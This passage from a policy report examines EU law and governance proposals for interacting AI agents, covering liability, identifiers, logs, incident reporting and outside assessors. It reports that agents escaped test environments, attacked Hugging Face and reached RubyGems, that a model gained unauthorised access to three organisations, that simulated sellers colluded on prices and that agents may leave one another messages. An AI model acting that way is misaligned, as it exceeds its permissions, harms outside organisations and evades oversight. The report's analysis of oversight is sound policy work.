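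A voluntary code of practice gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the Act. It does mention interaction. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk. But it names only four risks that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
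- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

A developer therefore has to consider interaction mainly where it could contribute to one of these systemic risks, or to another that the developer identifies. The chapter also gives examples of safeguards for making "ecosystems of AI agents" safe, such as identifying models and using special communication protocols, but a developer may choose others. The chapter applies to models and not to the systems built on them, so the three energy firms would have no duties under it.

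Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A Commission regulation in force since 10 August sets out how providers must give access to a model and how they can respond to the Commission's findings.

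Staffing may limit how much the Commission can do with these powers. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns agents that escaped test environments. In October, the Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

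On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this as covering everything before deployment, whether inside the company or outside it.

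The Commission takes a broader view of its powers. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers of advanced models must manage systemic risk from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said in the same article that there is no clear consensus. The Act is product legislation designed around a product's entry to the market, but these models harmed outsiders during testing.

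Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but this is unlikely to settle the dispute, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory and OpenAI intended to keep its agents in the laboratory.

The answer may also differ between models, because the exemption is easier to argue for the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack than for any model that was already on sale.

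A ruling against OpenAI would confirm that a developer must contain its own agents during tests. It would not solve the problem in the block of flats, because the agents there belonged to different firms and nothing escaped.

### Who pays the victims

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI. Claimants must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

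The households have a reasonable case. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. A firm that sells car charging for blocks of flats could probably foresee that other services would share the supply. If the court finds all three firms liable, their liability is joint and several, which means each household can recover its full €100 from any one of them, and the firms then divide the cost among themselves. The previous directive would not have covered this loss, because it excluded property damage below €500.

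The directive also makes proof easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order a firm to hand over relevant evidence, such as its agent's logs. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the firm then has to rebut it. A court can also presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule, but this doesn't help the households, because all three firms obeyed the rules.

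The bakery cannot recover its lost sales under the directive, because only people can claim, not companies. The directive also covers only injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, not lost sales. Many losses caused by business agents will be of this kind. The bakery would have to sue for negligence, which requires proof of fault. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

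Gori points out that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. If an agent escapes, courts will have to decide whether it is enough that the developer did not want the escape, or whether they should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

### Four tools and their costs

Liability law works better when a victim can find out whose agents were involved and what they did. Identifiers, logs and incident reports would supply that information. Joint liability determines who pays when blame cannot be divided. The last column lists the groups most likely to object.

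| Tool | What it fixes | Cost to privacy | Cost to competition | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Outsiders can find out who answers for an agent | Sellers could link one person's purchases | Whoever runs the registry could shut out rivals | Privacy groups and open-source developers |
| Shared logs | Investigators can read both halves of an exchange | Logs contain customers' messages and data | Firms could see one another's prices | Firms with trade secrets |
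| Incident reporting | Others can learn from a failure before it recurs | Reports may identify victims | The paperwork weighs most on small firms | Developers that fear lawsuits |
| Joint liability | Victims get paid even if nobody can divide the blame | Firms may monitor their partners more closely | It favours firms that can afford insurance | Insurers and wealthy defendants |

An agent identifier works like a vehicle's number plate. The operator registers its agent and receives a digital certificate. The agent then signs its messages with a secret key, and recipients can check the signature against the registry. With identifiers, the agents in the block of flats could have recognised one another and taken turns.

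An identifier shows who is behind an agent but doesn't show whether the agent is honest. One operator could register thousands of agents, so the registry has to link them all to that operator. Reid and colleagues note that agents' identities are short-lived and that threats such as dismissal do not deter them. Penalties therefore have to reach the people or firms responsible. To protect privacy, an agent could use a different identifier with each shop, and the registry could reveal the link between those identifiers only under a court order.

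Each firm holds only part of the record, a problem that shared logs address. But a log that every firm can read could help agents collude, as the public price board did for Anthropic's simulated sellers. It would be safer for each firm to keep its own log and send an outside body a digital fingerprint of every entry. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the entry's contents, but any later change to the entry would produce a different fingerprint. An investigator with a court order could then compare the firms' logs and check that nobody had altered them after sending the fingerprints. This would not detect an original entry that was false.

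Few developers disclose much about safety. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a survey of 30 agent products from 2025, in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported outside safety evaluations.

### Reporting incidents

The safety chapter of the EU's code already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and includes a root cause analysis.

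The deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. When an incident involves agents from several developers, each developer might wait for another to recognise the problem.

The power cut would probably not qualify, because €10,000 of losses in one building is unlikely to count as serious harm. If the same failure happened in 500 buildings, the losses would total €5 million, but each firm might see only a few complaints. Under the code, a developer's report on a serious incident should include patterns of near misses. A reporting system for interacting agents would also need to collect small failures and have someone compare reports from different firms.

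Companies may fail to report incidents even when they have a clear duty to do so. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. To make reporting less daunting, the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Aviation authorities go further by offering confidentiality to pilots who report near misses.

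### Does joint liability prevent accidents?

Joint liability compensates victims well but may do little to make firms more careful. Suppose a controller for the building's supply costs €600 a year, and without it there is a 15% chance each year of a €10,000 power cut. The expected loss is €1,500 a year, so the controller is worth buying. But if the three firms are liable for the whole loss and split it equally, each expects to pay only €500, so none would buy the controller alone. Holmström found this problem in teams that share their output.

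The firms would all gain by splitting the cost of the controller at €200 each, but they first have to know about one another, and identifiers would help them do so. Alternatively, the law could give the duty to whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply, probably the landlord in this case.

The main objection to joint liability is that it can be unfair. If two of the energy firms go bankrupt, the third pays everything, although it was no more at fault than the others. Many US states have restricted joint and several liability since the 1980s, after insurers and business groups complained that wealthy defendants were paying for other people's mistakes.

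### Three proposals

Three publications from 2026 take different approaches to governance. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* is a memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. It covers an agent's whole life cycle, including identification, testing, monitoring, incident reporting and incentives. It recommends automatic containment that can act as fast as the agents do, and using liability, insurance and public purchasing to reward safe behaviour.

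The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report with ten principles for managing agents. One of them, multi-agent stability, deals with faults that spread from agent to agent and grow as they spread. Its practices include limits on how far a fault can spread, how many agents can run at once, and how far they can delegate work, as well as isolation that keeps one agent's failure from reaching the rest. One company could adopt most of these, but the contributors accept that detecting and limiting failures across many deployments will need measures that no single party can take, and that the research is still at an early stage.

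Reid and colleagues' August framework, which the Australian government funded, starts from who has authority over the agents. If one organisation runs them all, it can impose whatever controls it likes. If several organisations join a shared scheme, such as an online marketplace, its rules can bind them all. In open environments, the default is to distrust and verify every counterparty, and any common rules depend on voluntary standards and public infrastructure. The framework makes no policy recommendations, but it identifies risks that no existing body can control.

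| Proposal | Who would act | What it could mean for the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| The memo | Developers, deployers, testers and regulators together; governments and insurers through incentives | Registered agents, a test with all three running, and an automatic cut-off |
| The Consensus | Developers build the safeguards, deployers set the limits, and cloud platforms isolate the agents | Each firm limits its own agent, but nobody limits the total |
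| The framework | One owner, the members of a shared scheme, or voluntary groups, depending on the setting | The landlord could make a shared limit a condition of using the supply |

The framework offers the most practical step for this case, which is for the landlord to make access conditional. This would turn three unconnected firms into members of a shared scheme without a new law. The same approach would suit app stores, marketplaces and payment networks. It also gives whoever controls access more power over everyone else, so competition authorities would need to watch how that power is used. Where nobody controls access, the memo's identifiers and reporting systems matter more, but somebody still has to pay for and run them.

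### Assessors inside the laboratories

Outside assessors can now see more of what happens inside some laboratories. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements OpenAI made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

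This access could reveal problems that no outsider would find, such as agents leaving one another messages during training, but the public may still not see the evidence. In METR's November assessment of how fast research at Anthropic was accelerating, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The EU's code is stricter in one respect: a signatory normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days when they come from outside evaluators monitoring a released model.

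An assessor inside one laboratory also sees only that laboratory's side of an interaction. When a customer's purchasing agent deals with a supplier's agent built on a rival's model, the full exchange may be in neither developer's records. Assessors at every major developer could still miss the power cut, because it depended on how three energy firms had set up their products in one basement. Finding such problems would require similar access to the companies that use agents, or to the marketplaces and networks where the agents meet.

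### Is existing law enough?

Some of this governance may need no new law. Companies are already responsible for what their software does on their behalf. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that it was a separate legal entity. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld trades made by two parties' programs at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew. Competition authorities can already prosecute firms that agree to fix prices through software, as the US Department of Justice did with an online poster seller in 2015. Product law will soon require courts to consider how products affect one another.

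There is also a case for waiting to write detailed rules. Reid and colleagues interviewed companies in mid-2026 and found that few of them deliberately connected agents to one another, so rules written now might suit systems that nobody ends up building. The Commission says it already has "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the powers exist but wants the AI Office to have more staff, money and political support.

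But each of these laws has a gap. Agency law links each agent to its principal, but in the block of flats all three principals followed the rules. The programmer's knowledge is less helpful when a language model worked out its own strategy. Competition law generally requires some agreement or contact between firms, so agents that learn to keep prices high just by watching one another may break no rule. Product liability law doesn't cover most business losses.

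Existing law is probably adequate for agents under one operator and for consumers hurt by a product whose maker they can find. The case for new rules is strongest for identifiers, tamper-evident logs and reports of small failures, because courts and regulators cannot apply existing law without knowing whose agents were involved and what they did. A new general liability regime is harder to justify until such records show how often harm occurs when no one is at fault.
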